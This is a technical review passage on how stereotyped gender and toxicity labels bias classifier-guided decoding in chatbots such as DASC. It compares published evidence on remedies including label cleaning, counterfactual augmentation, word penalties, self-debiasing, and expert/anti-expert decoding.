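Two studies from 2021 examined what happens when biased labels steer generation away from toxic language. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) describe two ways toxicity labels become linked with minority groups. Annotators unfamiliar with African-American English often mistake it for toxic language. Much real abuse also mentions the groups it targets, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" are common in comments that annotators correctly label toxic. Gender labels could have the same two problems, because annotators may infer gender from an occupation, and most soldiers in a correctly labelled corpus may be men.

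Xu and colleagues applied four methods to GPT-2, an early language model, using the same labelled comments for all of them:

- GeDi, a form of weighted decoding
- PPLM, which uses a classifier to alter the model's internal activations
- reranking, which chose the least toxic of ten outputs
- fine-tuning on non-toxic comments

They first measured perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text a lower probability. The test texts were non-toxic tweets in what they call White-Aligned English, equivalent tweets in African-American English, and tweets that mentioned minority identities. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 for the White-Aligned English tweets and by 4.3 for the tweets that mentioned minority identities.

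GeDi had a far larger effect at high strength. Perplexity was about three times as high for African-American English as for White-Aligned English without steering, and almost 400 times as high with strong steering. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean probability per token, so strongly steered GeDi gave a typical token of African-American English about 1/400 of the probability it gave one of White-Aligned English. Such rapid growth is expected when control strength is an exponent. However, the most extreme figures come from settings that damage all text. At GeDi's default strength, perplexity was nearly infinite, so Xu and colleagues used a hundredth of that strength for their main comparison.

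Crowdworkers also compared continuations from each method with those of ordinary GPT-2, for 50 prompts in each dialect. All four methods reduced toxicity, but the continuations' quality fell more for African-American English. The workers preferred GeDi for staying on topic half as often with these prompts as with White-Aligned ones.

These results are the closest evidence on how a biased classifier affects weighted decoding. They are not a controlled test of the labels, because Xu and colleagues did not retrain any method on corrected labels. Some of the decline may have other causes, since GPT-2 was already worse at African-American English, and the labelled data came from online comments while the test data came from Twitter. Still, the gap widened as steering became stronger in every method for which they measured perplexity, a pattern that biased labels explain well.

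Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, found a similar problem in a model with 1.4 billion parameters. They filtered the training data with Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier. The strictest filter left 22% of the documents. They measured loss, the logarithm of perplexity, on Wikipedia sentences about different groups.

The original model handled sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. After Welbl and colleagues filtered the training data, the loss rose more for female actors. Among the ethnic groups, it rose most for Hispanic Americans, even though the original model had done better on text about them than on text about European Americans. The classifier evidently introduced biases that the original model did not have. Stereotypes in gender-styled text may therefore come from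 the classifier as well as from the language model's ordinary training. But Welbl and colleagues did not measure these effects for PPLM, the only method they tested that steers the model during generation.

The classifier also became less reliable as a measure of toxicity. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the original model's outputs that Perspective flagged as probably toxic, and in 30.2% of those from the most strictly filtered model. One of the researchers read 50 of the flagged outputs that contained the word and judged only 34% to be toxic, with another 34% unclear. Once a method has removed most of the text that a classifier correctly flags, mistakes make up a larger share of what the classifier still flags.

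Welbl and colleagues also prove that a severe bias can have little effect on loss. Suppose a system generates complete texts and, when a classifier rejects one, still accepts it with probability ε. For a text of n tokens, this raises the loss per token by at most −(log ε)/n. With ε at one in 100 million and n at 100, the limit is about 0.18. A system could therefore reject almost every text about female actors while its average loss hardly changed. Stereotyped occupations could be similarly hard to detect from the loss, because "soldier" may be one token in a reply of twenty. Counting occupations in the generated replies would be a more direct test.

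Madhavan and Wadhawan applied their word-replacement measure to the same spurious correlations. The corrected toxicity scores of all four identity words they tested were below 0.22 with every classifier. They measured only the scores, so it remains unknown whether a generator steered by the corrected scores would write about these groups more often.

### Experiments that come closer to gender control

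No published experiment appears to have altered gender labels, retrained a classifier on them and measured the text that weighted decoding produces. Hu and Li's experiment on biographies varied the training method but not the labels. Two other experiments come closer to this design in different ways.

*PREADD* (2023) tests FUDGE, Yang and Klein's weighted-decoding method, with a classifier trained to recognise gender-stereotyped text. The test used sentences about 40 occupations, cut off just before a pronoun, and measured how far the probability of a female or male pronoun was from one half. FUDGE barely changed this distance. *PREADD* suggests that the training set of 792 examples was too small for the classifier to learn such a subtle attribute.

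This shows that labels affect the output only if the classifier learns from them, but it is weak evidence that stereotypes in gender-style labels are harmless. To recognise a stereotyped sentence, a classifier has to learn which pronouns fit which occupations. A gender-style classifier only has to learn the much simpler pattern that "soldier" tends to occur under the label "male", and the Chinese dataset gives it almost 16,000 replies with a gendered label to learn from.

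In the second experiment, Dinan and colleagues varied the source of the gender labels used to train chatbots with control codes. The labels came either from their own classifier or from a list of gendered words. The classifier's labels could describe the person a sentence is about, the person it addresses, or the speaker. The researchers then had the chatbots reply to 1,000 opening lines and counted the gendered words in the replies.

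| Labels used for control | Masculine share of gendered words, feminine style requested | Masculine share, masculine style requested | Gendered words, feminine / masculine style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 18.2% | 94.8% | 1,158 / 1,459 |
| Classifier: person spoken about | 19.7% | 91.6% | 1,151 / 800 |
| Classifier: person spoken to | 48.0% | 75.0% | 246 / 372 |
| Classifier: speaker | 51.0% | 71.6% | 227 / 402 |

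The choice of labels clearly had a large effect on the words. With labels for the speaker, which correspond to gender style, the chatbot used far fewer gendered words, and about half of them were masculine even when the request was for a feminine style. It may have expressed the speaker's gender in other ways, such as through topics or occupations, which counting gendered words could not detect. The labels differed in meaning as well as quality, so the experiment can't show how a stereotyped label compares with a sound one.

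### How far the results apply to weighted decoding

The toxicity experiments steer text away from an attribute, while gender control steers it towards one. When a system multiplies by the classifier's probability, this direction affects how much a biased score changes a word's probability. Suppose a classifier gives the word "gay" a 0.9 chance of being toxic and an ordinary word a 0.1 chance. Steering away from toxicity at α = 1 multiplies their probabilities by 0.1 and 0.9, which makes "gay" nine times less likely relative to the ordinary word. If "soldier" has a male score of 0.9 and an ordinary word has 0.5, steering towards male style at α = 1 makes "soldier" only 1.8 times more likely relative to the ordinary word.

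The difference could disappear in practice. If most replies in the training data have the neutral label, an ordinary word may have a male score closer to 0.1, and "soldier" would again gain a factor of nine. DASC also appears to add logits, which makes the effect of a high score even larger. Xu and colleagues' results therefore support the claim that a biased classifier can strongly affect token choice, but the size of the effect for toxicity is weak evidence of its size for gender.

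By contrast, Gaebler and colleagues' experiment isolates the effect of gender-stereotyped labels but doesn't involve choosing tokens. Its reward models chose between two finished responses, one for each job, so the language model's probabilities didn't affect the choice. In weighted decoding, those probabilities also affect which token is chosen, and many replies never mention an occupation. The labels should therefore have a weaker effect on average, though perhaps not after an opening such as "I work as a", where several occupations are plausible.

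The task also differed, since the fine-tuned models recommended jobs to a man or a woman, whereas DASC generates text in the voice of one. This probably doesn't protect DASC from biased labels, because its classifier only has to link a word to a label, while the reward models had to learn a link between a name and a job.

The amount of bias is harder to compare. Gaebler and colleagues could set it precisely, up to the point where every preference was stereotyped, but nobody has measured what share of the Chinese gender labels rest on stereotypes. It is therefore unclear which value of q, if any, resembles the data behind DASC. Even a small share could matter if it is concentrated in a few occupations. For example, if annotators labelled most replies about soldiers as male, the classifier would learn that association even if nearly all the other labels were sound.

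## Trials of cleaning and rebalancing the labels

The first remedy that Zhang and colleagues proposed for DASC's stereotyped replies was to clean the gender-biased labels. Nobody appears to have published a trial of this on gender-style labels. The closest evidence comes from toxicity classifiers, for which correcting a few labels worked better than automatic filtering, and from language models retrained on text with a more even mix of genders.

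### What cleaning would change

A developer would first search the replies that people tagged as male or female for those in which only the content supports the tag. The developer would keep the male label on "My wife is calling" but change the label on "We got up at five in the barracks" to neutral or remove the reply from the dataset. The developer would then retrain the gender classifier, use it to relabel the conversation corpus, and retrain DASC on the result. The last two steps are essential because DASC does not train directly on the human labels.

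One person could check all 15,894 replies with a gendered label in the 2020 Chinese dataset by hand in about 130 hours, at 30 seconds each. The original annotators judged only how likely a man or a woman was to say each sentence. A checker could instead mark the words that reveal the speaker's gender, and any reply without such words would be a candidate for relabelling.

In the earlier example of a male-style chatbot completing "I work as a", the language model gave "soldier" and "nurse" a probability of 0.2 each and "teacher" 0.6. The table shows how these probabilities change as cleaning corrects the classifier's scores, if the system multiplies by the classifier's probability at α = 1.

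| P(male) after soldier, nurse, teacher | soldier | nurse | teacher | Odds of soldier against nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1, 0.5 (before cleaning) | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 9 |
| 0.5, 0.1, 0.5 (soldier corrected) | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 5 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 (soldier and nurse corrected) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1 |

Correcting "soldier" alone ends its advantage over "teacher", but the classifier still makes "nurse" less likely. Once all three scores are 0.5, the chatbot picks an occupation just as the language model would on its own. That is a good result here only because the language model considers "soldier" and "nurse" equally likely. If it gave them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, perhaps because the speaker had already mentioned a wife, cleaning would reduce the odds of "soldier" over "nurse" from 27:1 to 3:1, and further cleaning would not lower them.

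Cleaning can also go too far. About 17% of the replies in the Chinese dataset have a male label, so a word that carries no information about gender should score about 0.17 for male, not 0.5. If a developer relabelled every reply about soldiers as neutral, including "I'm a soldier and my wife hates it", the score of "soldier" would drop to almost zero. The chatbot would then avoid mentioning soldiers in both male and female style. Deletion has the same risk, because if 90 of 100 replies about soldiers had a male label and the developer deleted all 90, only neutral ones would remain.

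### Why error-finding tools can miss a stereotype

For larger datasets, developers often use a model to find suspicious labels. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a widely applicable method. It predicts each example's label with a classifier trained without that example. For each class, it then averages the classifier's confidence in that class over the examples that carry its label, and uses this average as a threshold. If an example is labeled "female" but its predicted probability of "male" reaches the male threshold, the method flags the label as a probable error.

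Comparing labels with the classifier's confident predictions works well for finding random mistakes. If an annotator accidentally tags "I'm a gentleman" as female, the classifier will still confidently predict male because many similar replies are labeled correctly.

A stereotype is a systematic mistake, and the classifier learns it. Suppose annotators tagged 90% of neutral replies about the barracks as male and the rest, correctly, as neutral. A well-trained classifier gives each of these replies a 0.9 probability of being male and 0.1 of being neutral. If both thresholds are 0.85, the method passes all the biased labels and flags the correct neutral ones, because their male probability is above the threshold. A developer who accepted its suggestions would end up with all of these replies labeled male.

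Northcutt and colleagues assume that the chance of a wrong label depends on the example's true class but not on its text. Gender-biased labels break that assumption, since annotators are more likely to tag a neutral reply as male if it mentions the army than if it mentions the weather.

Collecting more labels of the same kind would not help either. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) breaks down what a classifier learns from imperfect labels. Applied to gender, the formula is:

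P(tagged male | text) = P(male | text) + P(wrongly tagged male | text) − P(wrongly tagged not male | text)

If the correct score for "soldier" is 0.5 and annotators wrongly tag another 40% of replies containing the word as male, the classifier learns 0.9. A larger sample only makes its estimate of 0.9 more precise.

Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, compared individual and shared labeling mistakes. They used tweets in which both experts and crowdworkers had tagged each word's part of speech. In one version of the data, they replaced 5% of the expert labels with those of individual crowdworkers who disagreed. In the other, they used the crowdworkers' majority vote, which differed from the expert label for 20% of words. They then ranked the labels by how improbable they were under a fine-tuned language model, and examined as many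 top-ranked labels as there were errors.

In the first version, 66% of the examined labels were wrong, about 13 times the rate expected by chance. In the second, 48% were wrong, just over twice the chance rate. The two kinds of error had opposite effects on measured accuracy.

| Source of the errors | Accuracy against the flawed labels | Accuracy against the expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| Individual crowdworkers | 89.3% | 92.8% |
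| Majority of crowdworkers | 89.3% | 82.0% |

Individual labeling mistakes made the model look less accurate than it was. Correcting the top-ranked labels in the validation and test data fixed this, bringing measured accuracy to 92.9% and actual accuracy to 93.0%. Shared mistakes made the model look more accurate than it was, and the same correction barely helped, leaving measured accuracy at 88.5% and actual accuracy at 82.0%. Shared mistakes could also make the 94.98% accuracy of DASC's gender classifier too high.

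Comparing annotators can sometimes expose a systematic bias. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) describes a 1979 statistical method that estimates the true labels and each annotator's reliability together, which separates an annotator's consistent bias from random errors. But the method would have difficulty detecting a stereotype that all the annotators share. It also requires each annotator's labels, which neither description of the Chinese dataset reports.

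A large language model could check the labels instead, since it did not learn from them. *Humans Hallucinate Too* (2025) uses language models to filter and correct unreasonable labels on subjective tasks, and reports that people preferred the corrections. But on a dataset about reclaimed slurs, the method did noticeably worse with data from the group concerned than with data from outsiders.

Language models can also add their own spurious correlations. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) examines comments that a separate classifier scored as clearly harmless. Haiku, one of Anthropic's Claude models, was 3.8 to 12.7 times as likely to flag such a comment as toxic if it contained three or more second-person words, such as "you". Rewriting second-person comments in the third person reduced these false alarms by 3.7 to 8.1 percentage points. A developer could test a gender labeller similarly, by changing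 the speaker's occupation and checking whether the label changes.

### Correcting labels compared with filtering text

Zhang and colleagues cite *RealToxicityPrompts*, by Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in support of cleaning biased labels, but that paper tests ways to make GPT-2's output less toxic, not label cleaning. Gehman and colleagues scored web documents with Perspective API, the toxicity classifier that Welbl and colleagues later used, and trained GPT-2 further on the non-toxic ones. They then generated 25 continuations of each harmless prompt. The original model produced at least one toxic continuation for 48% of prompts, compared with 23% after the further training and 44% after training with "toxic" and "non-toxic" control tokens. They also tried several methods that changed only the decoding.

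Gehman and colleagues showed that the choice of training text matters, but they did not correct any labels. They also relied on a classifier they knew to be biased, and filtering gendered replies with DASC's existing classifier would have the same weakness.

*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared label correction with other methods. The data were 86,000 tweets, 32,000 of which annotators had labelled as hateful or abusive. The toxic label was correlated with African-American English.

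To correct the labels, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-3 rewrite toxic-labelled tweets from African-American English into White-Aligned English. If a classifier classified the rewritten tweet as non-toxic, they changed the original tweet's label to non-toxic. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels. When three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes, they agreed with 84% on average.

They compared this with two automatic approaches. One kept only a third of the training tweets, chosen by how easily a model learned them. The other trained the classifier alongside a second model that used only dialect, so that the main classifier would rely on other features. The table shows how often the resulting classifiers wrongly flagged African-American English as toxic, and how often they flagged tweets by self-identified Black and White authors in a separate collection.

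| Training method | Harmless African-American English flagged | Tweets by Black authors flagged | Tweets by White authors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| Training against dialect | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% |
| Random third | 16.7% | 13.2% | 8.3% |
| Hardest third | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| Easiest third | 19.5% | 16.3% | 8.5% |
| Corrected labels | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% |

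Correcting little more than 1% of the labels helped more than discarding two thirds of the data. The corrected data had a stronger correlation between dialect and toxicity than the hardest third did (0.35 compared with 0.29), yet produced the fairer classifier. A developer therefore can't judge a cleaned dataset by its correlations alone, and has to test the retrained classifier. After correction, the classifier still flagged Black authors about one and a half times as often as White authors. Zhou and colleagues also warn against using GPT-3 translations in a real system, because GPT-3's training data probably contained little African-American English.

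For gender, a developer could have a language model rewrite a reply about the barracks as one about a school, leaving any mention of the speaker's gender unchanged. If the predicted label changed from male to neutral, the original label probably depended on the occupation. Keeping only hard examples seems less suitable because it would remove easily classified replies with phrases such as "I am a woman" and "my wife", whose labels are among the most reliable in the dataset.

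### Adding counterexamples

Counterfactual data augmentation adds copies of existing sentences with the gendered words swapped, such as "he" for "she". The label usually stays the same. In *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025), for example, the researchers doubled a training set of 100 captions by changing each person's gender and keeping the emotion labels. When the label records gender style, it has to change too. For example, "I'm a soldier and my wife worries", labelled male, gets a copy with "husband" in place of "wife", labelled female.

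Swapping gendered words can't by itself repair a label that depends only on a reply's content, because the reply has no gendered word to swap. Suppose 90 of 100 replies about soldiers have a male label, and 30 of those mention a wife or another marker of the speaker's gender. Adding a swapped copy of each of those 30 creates 30 female replies, which lowers the male share from 90% to 69%. If the developer also relabels the other 60 male replies as neutral, the dataset has 30 male, 30 female and 70 neutral replies about soldiers. "Soldier" is then equally common under both gendered labels, and cleaning has not made it unusually rare under either.

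In *Queens are Powerful too*, Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2019) tried swapping and two other methods on LIGHT, a set of conversations that crowdworkers wrote as characters in a fantasy game. LIGHT had 258 male and 159 female characters, and 73% of its gendered words were masculine. A chatbot trained on it exaggerated the imbalance. Even where the only gendered words in the crowdworker's reply were feminine, nearly 78% of the chatbot's gendered words were masculine.

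For the second method, the researchers commissioned 507 new conversations, using characters they had rebalanced by hand. They had asked crowdworkers to invent diverse characters and avoid stereotypes, but still received three times as many men as women. They therefore discarded the new male characters. A developer who commissioned new gender-style data could face a similar problem. The third method used control tokens to indicate whether each reply contained masculine words, feminine words, both or neither.

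All three methods improved the balance of gendered words, and combining them worked best. A safety classifier rated 10.4% of the combined model's replies as offensive, compared with 14.3% for the ordinary chatbot and 13.0% for the human-written replies. When the researchers set the combined model to use no gendered words, human evaluators found it harder to guess the speaker's gender but considered the conversations just as engaging.

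These results provide little information about stereotyped occupations. Dinan and colleagues mostly counted words from lists, so a queen who embroiders all day improves the balance as much as one who leads an army. Their lists also missed "wench" and "hag", which are common in LIGHT.

Swapping can also change the language model's own preferences, which label cleaning does not affect. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (Parihar, Parde and colleagues, 2026) compared plain swapping with a version in which Llama 3 rewrote the swapped sentences to sound more natural. The researchers then removed the 30% of these sentences on which the model being trained was most uncertain. The table shows the results for GPT-2 on StereoSet, a test of stereotyped sentence completions. The first score is the share of cases in which the model preferred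 the stereotype, with 50% meaning no bias. The second is the share in which it preferred a meaningful completion to a meaningless one.

| Training | Preferred the stereotype | Preferred a meaningful completion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 77.5% |
| Plain swapping | 57.3% | 69.6% |
| Swapping and rewriting | 56.1% | 75.3% |

Rewriting restored most of the language ability lost through plain swapping, and the pattern was similar for BERT. But more than half of the original bias remained after plain swapping, and nearly half remained after rewriting. The models were also small; the largest had about a billion parameters.

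Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, had less success with larger models. They removed strongly worded stereotypes from a text collection, replaced some of the other sentences with swapped versions, and fine-tuned models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on the result. This reduced the bias in the data, but the models did not consistently improve on bias tests. They also note that many earlier studies failed to separate the effect of debiased data from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

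This is probably too pessimistic a guide to cleaning gender-style labels, because a gender classifier learns what "male style" means mainly from its labelled examples, whereas a language model has already learned associations from a vast amount of text. But the classifier also starts from a pretrained model. If that model already associates "sergeant" with men, correcting the replies about soldiers may not be enough, and the developer may need to add neutral replies about other occupations. Görge and colleagues' filter would also miss many of the relevant replies, such as "We got up at five in the barracks", because it examines only sentences that name a group, like "women".

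### What cleaner labels would cost

Relabelling reduces the number of gendered examples. If a fifth of the gendered labels in the Chinese dataset depended on content alone (an invented figure), relabelling those examples would leave about 12,700. That is probably enough to train a classifier, though male replies could become scarce, since the dataset has only 5,184 of them.

Measured accuracy could fall even if the classifier improved. The relabelled replies would make up about 10% of the dataset, so a classifier that got every corrected label right would score just under 90% against the old labels. Zhou and colleagues' corrected classifier had an F1 score, which combines missed toxic tweets and false alarms, of 91.6, down from 92.3. They caution, however, that the test labels contained the same bias and could reward a classifier for exploiting it. For the same reason, DASC's control accuracy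 would need a new test, with replies that people had labelled under the stricter rule.

The style itself would suffer most. Without stereotyped content, a male reply in Mandarin has to rely on statements such as "I'm a man", mentions of a wife, and forms of address such as "bro". Weighted decoding would favour these at every step, so the chatbot might mention its wife in a conversation about the weather, much as the 2020 chatbot added "I like him" to a reply about school. A lower control strength would make this rarer, but more replies would count as failures. It would be more sensible to accept neutral replies as correct unless the conversation calls for the speaker's gender. The human evaluation by Dinan and colleagues suggests that users would not find neutral replies less engaging.

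## Trials of penalising stereotyped words during decoding

Zhang and colleagues' second proposed remedy is to find the biased tokens and penalise them during weighted decoding. A developer could add such a penalty to a finished system because it only changes the logits of the listed tokens, whereas cleaning the labels means retraining both the classifier and the chatbot. Zhang and colleagues did not try the penalty, and nobody appears to have published a trial of it on gender style. The nearest trials concern ordinary language models that reproduce stereotypes.

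### Finding the stereotyped words

A developer could find suspect words with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which Su and colleagues used to pick out stylistic words for their 2020 chatbots. A word's PMI with a label is the logarithm of the ratio of the label's share among replies that contain the word to its share among all replies.

In the human-labelled Chinese data, 16.8% of replies have the male label. Suppose (these figures are invented) that 90% of replies containing "soldier" and 98% of those containing "wife" have that label. With natural logarithms, "soldier" then scores 1.68 and "wife" 1.76, both close to the maximum of 1.78. A person has to sort the list because the scores are so similar.

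*Quantifying Gender Bias Towards Politicians in Cross-Lingual Language Models*, a 2021 paper that also uses PMI, makes a similar judgement. It treats a high score for "pregnant" with women as expected, but says that "successful" and "intelligent" should ideally score about zero for every gender. For gender style, the developer would put "soldier" on the penalty list, but not "my husband" or "I am a man".

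Scoring only single words misses context. "I am a man" clearly marks the speaker's gender, but "man" also occurs in neutral replies such as "that man is my boss", so it may score lower than "soldier". Scoring short phrases as well would help.

Rare words are another problem, because a word that occurs only once, in a male reply, gets the maximum score. *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* (2021) shows that a PMI-based comparison of two groups is approximately an odds ratio, which has a standard confidence interval. If a word occurs in three of the 5,184 male replies and one of the 10,710 female ones, the odds ratio is about 6, but the 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 60, so there is too little evidence to penalise the word.

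In Chinese, the tokens may also be smaller than words. DASC's parameter counts imply a vocabulary of about 21,000 tokens, the size of a common Chinese vocabulary in which nearly every character is its own token. The character 士 occurs in the words for "soldier" (士兵), "nurse" (护士) and "lady" (女士), so a penalty on it would affect all three. The penalty should apply only to a token that completes a listed word.

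### Setting the penalty

In the earlier example, a chatbot set to male style completes "I work as a", and the classifier's odds of "male" are 9 for "soldier", 1/9 for "nurse" and 1 for "teacher". If the system adds logits, as DASC appears to, then at α = 1 the classifier raises the logit of "soldier" by log 9, or 2.20, and lowers that of "nurse" by the same amount. The table shows what happens when a developer applies the opposite adjustments and later changes the control strength.

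| Setting | soldier | nurse | teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| α = 1, no adjustment | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| α = 1, soldier −2.20 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| α = 1, soldier −2.20, nurse +2.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| α = 2, same adjustments | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| α = 0.5, same adjustments | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

A penalty on "soldier" leaves "nurse" almost as unlikely as before. Undoing the stereotype takes a bonus as well, which Zhang and colleagues did not mention. (In a system that multiplies by the classifier's probability, the adjustments would be −0.59 and +1.61.)

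Both adjustments are right for only one control strength. Raising α to 2 doubles the classifier's influence but leaves the adjustments unchanged, so the original bias returns in full. Lowering α to 0.5 makes the adjustments too large, and the male character becomes nine times as likely to be a nurse as a soldier. The developer could avoid this by multiplying the adjustments by α. This scaling would be essential with a method like ECO Decoding, which changes the strength from token to token.

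The adjustments also have to depend on the requested style. If the developer penalises both "soldier" and "nurse" by 2.20 in every reply, and the female scores mirror the male ones, the probability of "soldier" falls from 74% to 25% in male style and from 0.9% to 0.3% in female style. This removes most of the few women soldiers, but a male character is still 81 times as likely as a female one to be a soldier, so the stereotype is no weaker by this measure.

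A simpler solution is to exempt the listed words from the classifier. The system would give every listed occupation the same classifier score, such as the average for occupations, so that only the language model's probabilities determine the choice among them. This works at any control strength and for either style. Like cleaning the labels, it leaves the language model's own stereotypes in place.

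### What a word list misses

An exemption or penalty for "soldier" does not cover "sergeant". Suppose the language model's 0.2 for "soldier" is split into 0.15 for "soldier" and 0.05 for "sergeant", and both have odds of 9. With a penalty of 2.20 on "soldier" alone, the probability of "sergeant" rises to 37%, and the two words together still have 49%. DASC is especially prone to this because it gives similar scores to tokens that are close together in its attribute space.

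The association can also move to words that don't name an occupation, such as "barracks". *Guilt by Association* (2026) measured how gender-associated concepts in a prompt affect the next word. In all four base models it tested, female-associated concepts shifted the odds towards female words and male-associated concepts towards male ones. The shifts also appeared when the connection was indirect, though they were smaller for female concepts. A list of every word with such a connection would cover much of the language.

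In *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021) prevented GPT-2 XL from generating any of 403 banned words and gave it 1,225 prompts that tend to produce very toxic text. The share of continuations with an undesirable attribute, averaged over six attributes such as threats and profanity, fell from 39.4% to 27.2%. Most of this text remained because a model can write offensive text with ordinary words. The list also contained "sex" and "tied up", which are often harmless.

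Whether a stereotyped occupation word is appropriate depends even more on context. "Soldier" is the right word if the character has already mentioned joining the army, and a penalty might make the chatbot contradict itself. Exempting the word from the classifier is safer because the language model can still use the earlier statement.

Blocking words can also remove all mention of a group or subject. Xu and colleagues cite Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which could talk about Christianity but not Islam. They argue that such avoidance stigmatises the people concerned. A chatbot that never mentions soldiers or nurses would do less harm, but soldiers and nurses would find it odd to talk to.

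### Self-debiasing

Schick and colleagues proposed a method that needs no list. At each step, the language model calculates the next word's probability twice, once normally and once after an introduction that encourages the unwanted behaviour, such as "The following text discriminates against people because of their gender". If the introduction makes a word more likely, the method reduces the word's normal probability:

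new probability ∝ p(w) · e^(λ · [p(w) − p_biased(w)])

The penalty leaves the probability of every other word unchanged, apart from the final rescaling. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. If "soldier" has a probability of 0.2 normally and 0.3 after the introduction, setting λ to 10 multiplies its probability by e^(−1), or about 0.37.

The formula uses the difference between the two probabilities, so it has little effect on rare words. A word whose probability rises tenfold, from 0.001 to 0.01, keeps 91% of its probability at λ = 10. A rare stereotyped occupation could therefore receive little penalty even when the biased introduction makes it much more likely.

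At λ = 10, self-debiasing worked about as well as banning words, reducing the average share of undesirable continuations to 28.8%. At λ = 100, the share fell to 17.6%, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 17.5 to 21.4. Three crowdworkers judged each continuation of 100 prompts. The share they considered toxic fell from 39.0% to 19.7%, and they found the text slightly more fluent. Perspective API, the automatic grader, flagged each kind of undesirable text about twice as often as the crowdworkers did, but the relative improvement was similar.

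The evidence on gender is weaker. Schick and colleagues used CrowS-Pairs, which measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped of two sentences. The ideal score is 50%.

| Model | Gender, before | Gender, after | Occupation and social class, before | Occupation and social class, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 58.0% | 51.9% | 59.9% | 60.5% |
| BERT-large | 55.3% | 54.2% | 56.4% | 51.2% |
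| RoBERTa-large | 58.4% | 54.2% | 66.9% | 64.5% |

For all three models, gender scores improved but sexual orientation scores got worse. Schick and colleagues suggest that both sentences in a pair are sometimes discriminatory, so the method penalises both. None of the models generated text in this test.

Self-debiasing is attractive for gender style because it doesn't use the suspect labels. But "I work as a soldier" does not discriminate against anyone, and an introduction about discrimination may not make it more likely. The developer would need a description of occupational stereotypes that the language model could apply. In a related test, the smallest GPT-2 model identified none of the six undesirable attributes better than chance, while the largest averaged 72.7% accuracy. Schick and colleagues also warn that the method often penalises harmless words and considers only the text written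 so far. It can't take into account that the next sentence will be about a woman commanding the soldiers.

In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Dialogue Generation*, Lau (2021) applied self-debiasing to chatbots. Lau gave them 2,000 hostile, sexist tweets and asked whether each was acceptable. A RoBERTa-based classifier then labelled whether each reply agreed with the tweet, and Lau compared its labels with human judgement on 200 replies from each chatbot. Two of the chatbots were versions of Blender 90M that Lau had fine-tuned with control codes, one for gendered words and the other for gendered words and stereotypes.

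| Chatbot | Agreed, no debiasing | Agreed, λ = 50 | Grader's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codes for gendered words | 43.8% | 34.9% | 70% |
| Codes for gendered words and stereotypes | 54.5% | 47.4% | 69% |
| Blender 90M | 20.6% | 21.2% | 39% |

The first two chatbots agreed less often after self-debiasing, which is encouraging. But the grader was wrong on about three in ten of their replies, and Lau checked it only on replies from before the debiasing. For ordinary Blender, the grader was barely better than guessing among its three answers, so we can learn almost nothing from the last row. Rejecting a hostile tweet is also a different skill from avoiding stereotyped occupations.

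### Expert and anti-expert models

A second approach compares two small models that have learned opposite habits. Tong, Zemour and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Resource Efficient and Interpretable Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models*, trained an "anti-expert" on stereotyped sentences and an "expert" on anti-stereotypical ones. They combined these with a larger model:

new probability ∝ P(w) · [P_expert(w) / P_anti-expert(w)]^α

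This has the same form as weighted decoding, with the ratio of the two small models' probabilities in place of the classifier's score. For gender, fine-tuning the small models took about five minutes and used only 505 Reddit sentences of each kind. The table shows the results at α = 1. The first three measures compare text or probabilities for men and women, and lower is better for each. For the stereotype score, 50 is best.

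| Measure | GPT-2 Medium, before | GPT-2 Medium, after | Llama 3.2 3B, before | Llama 3.2 3B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in how favourably the text portrays each group | 1.97 | 1.47 | 1.56 | 1.07 |
| Difference in toxicity | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Difference in next-word probabilities | 13.53 | 12.98 | 19.41 | 25.82 |
| Stereotype score | 65.58 | 63.12 | 67.30 | 62.39 |
| Perplexity | 19.10 | 20.12 | 10.36 | 11.03 |

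For Llama, two measures of bias improved and two got worse. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that such measures often disagree. They ran each experiment once, so small differences may be due to chance.

The probabilities of individual occupations are more informative for this question. After the prompt "The woman works in the hospital, she is a", GPT-2 Small assigned "nurse" about ten times the probability it did when the prompt described a man. The two small models lowered the probability of "nurse" and raised that of "doctor" for women, as intended. But they tended to avoid "nurse" altogether, when ideally they would have shifted its probability between men and women while keeping the word as common overall.

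Tong and colleagues trace this to the training pairs. If the anti-expert learns from "The woman works as a nurse" and the expert from "The woman works as a doctor", only the occupation differs, so the word "nurse" becomes undesirable. They suggest that "The man works as a nurse" might be a better counterpart. For gender style, the expert would probably need both counterparts to learn to vary gender and occupation independently.

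The small models also depend on labels. One published "anti-stereotype" example is "the programming lady is probably cute and really nice". The woman in this sentence has a technical job, but an expert trained on many such sentences could learn a different stereotype.

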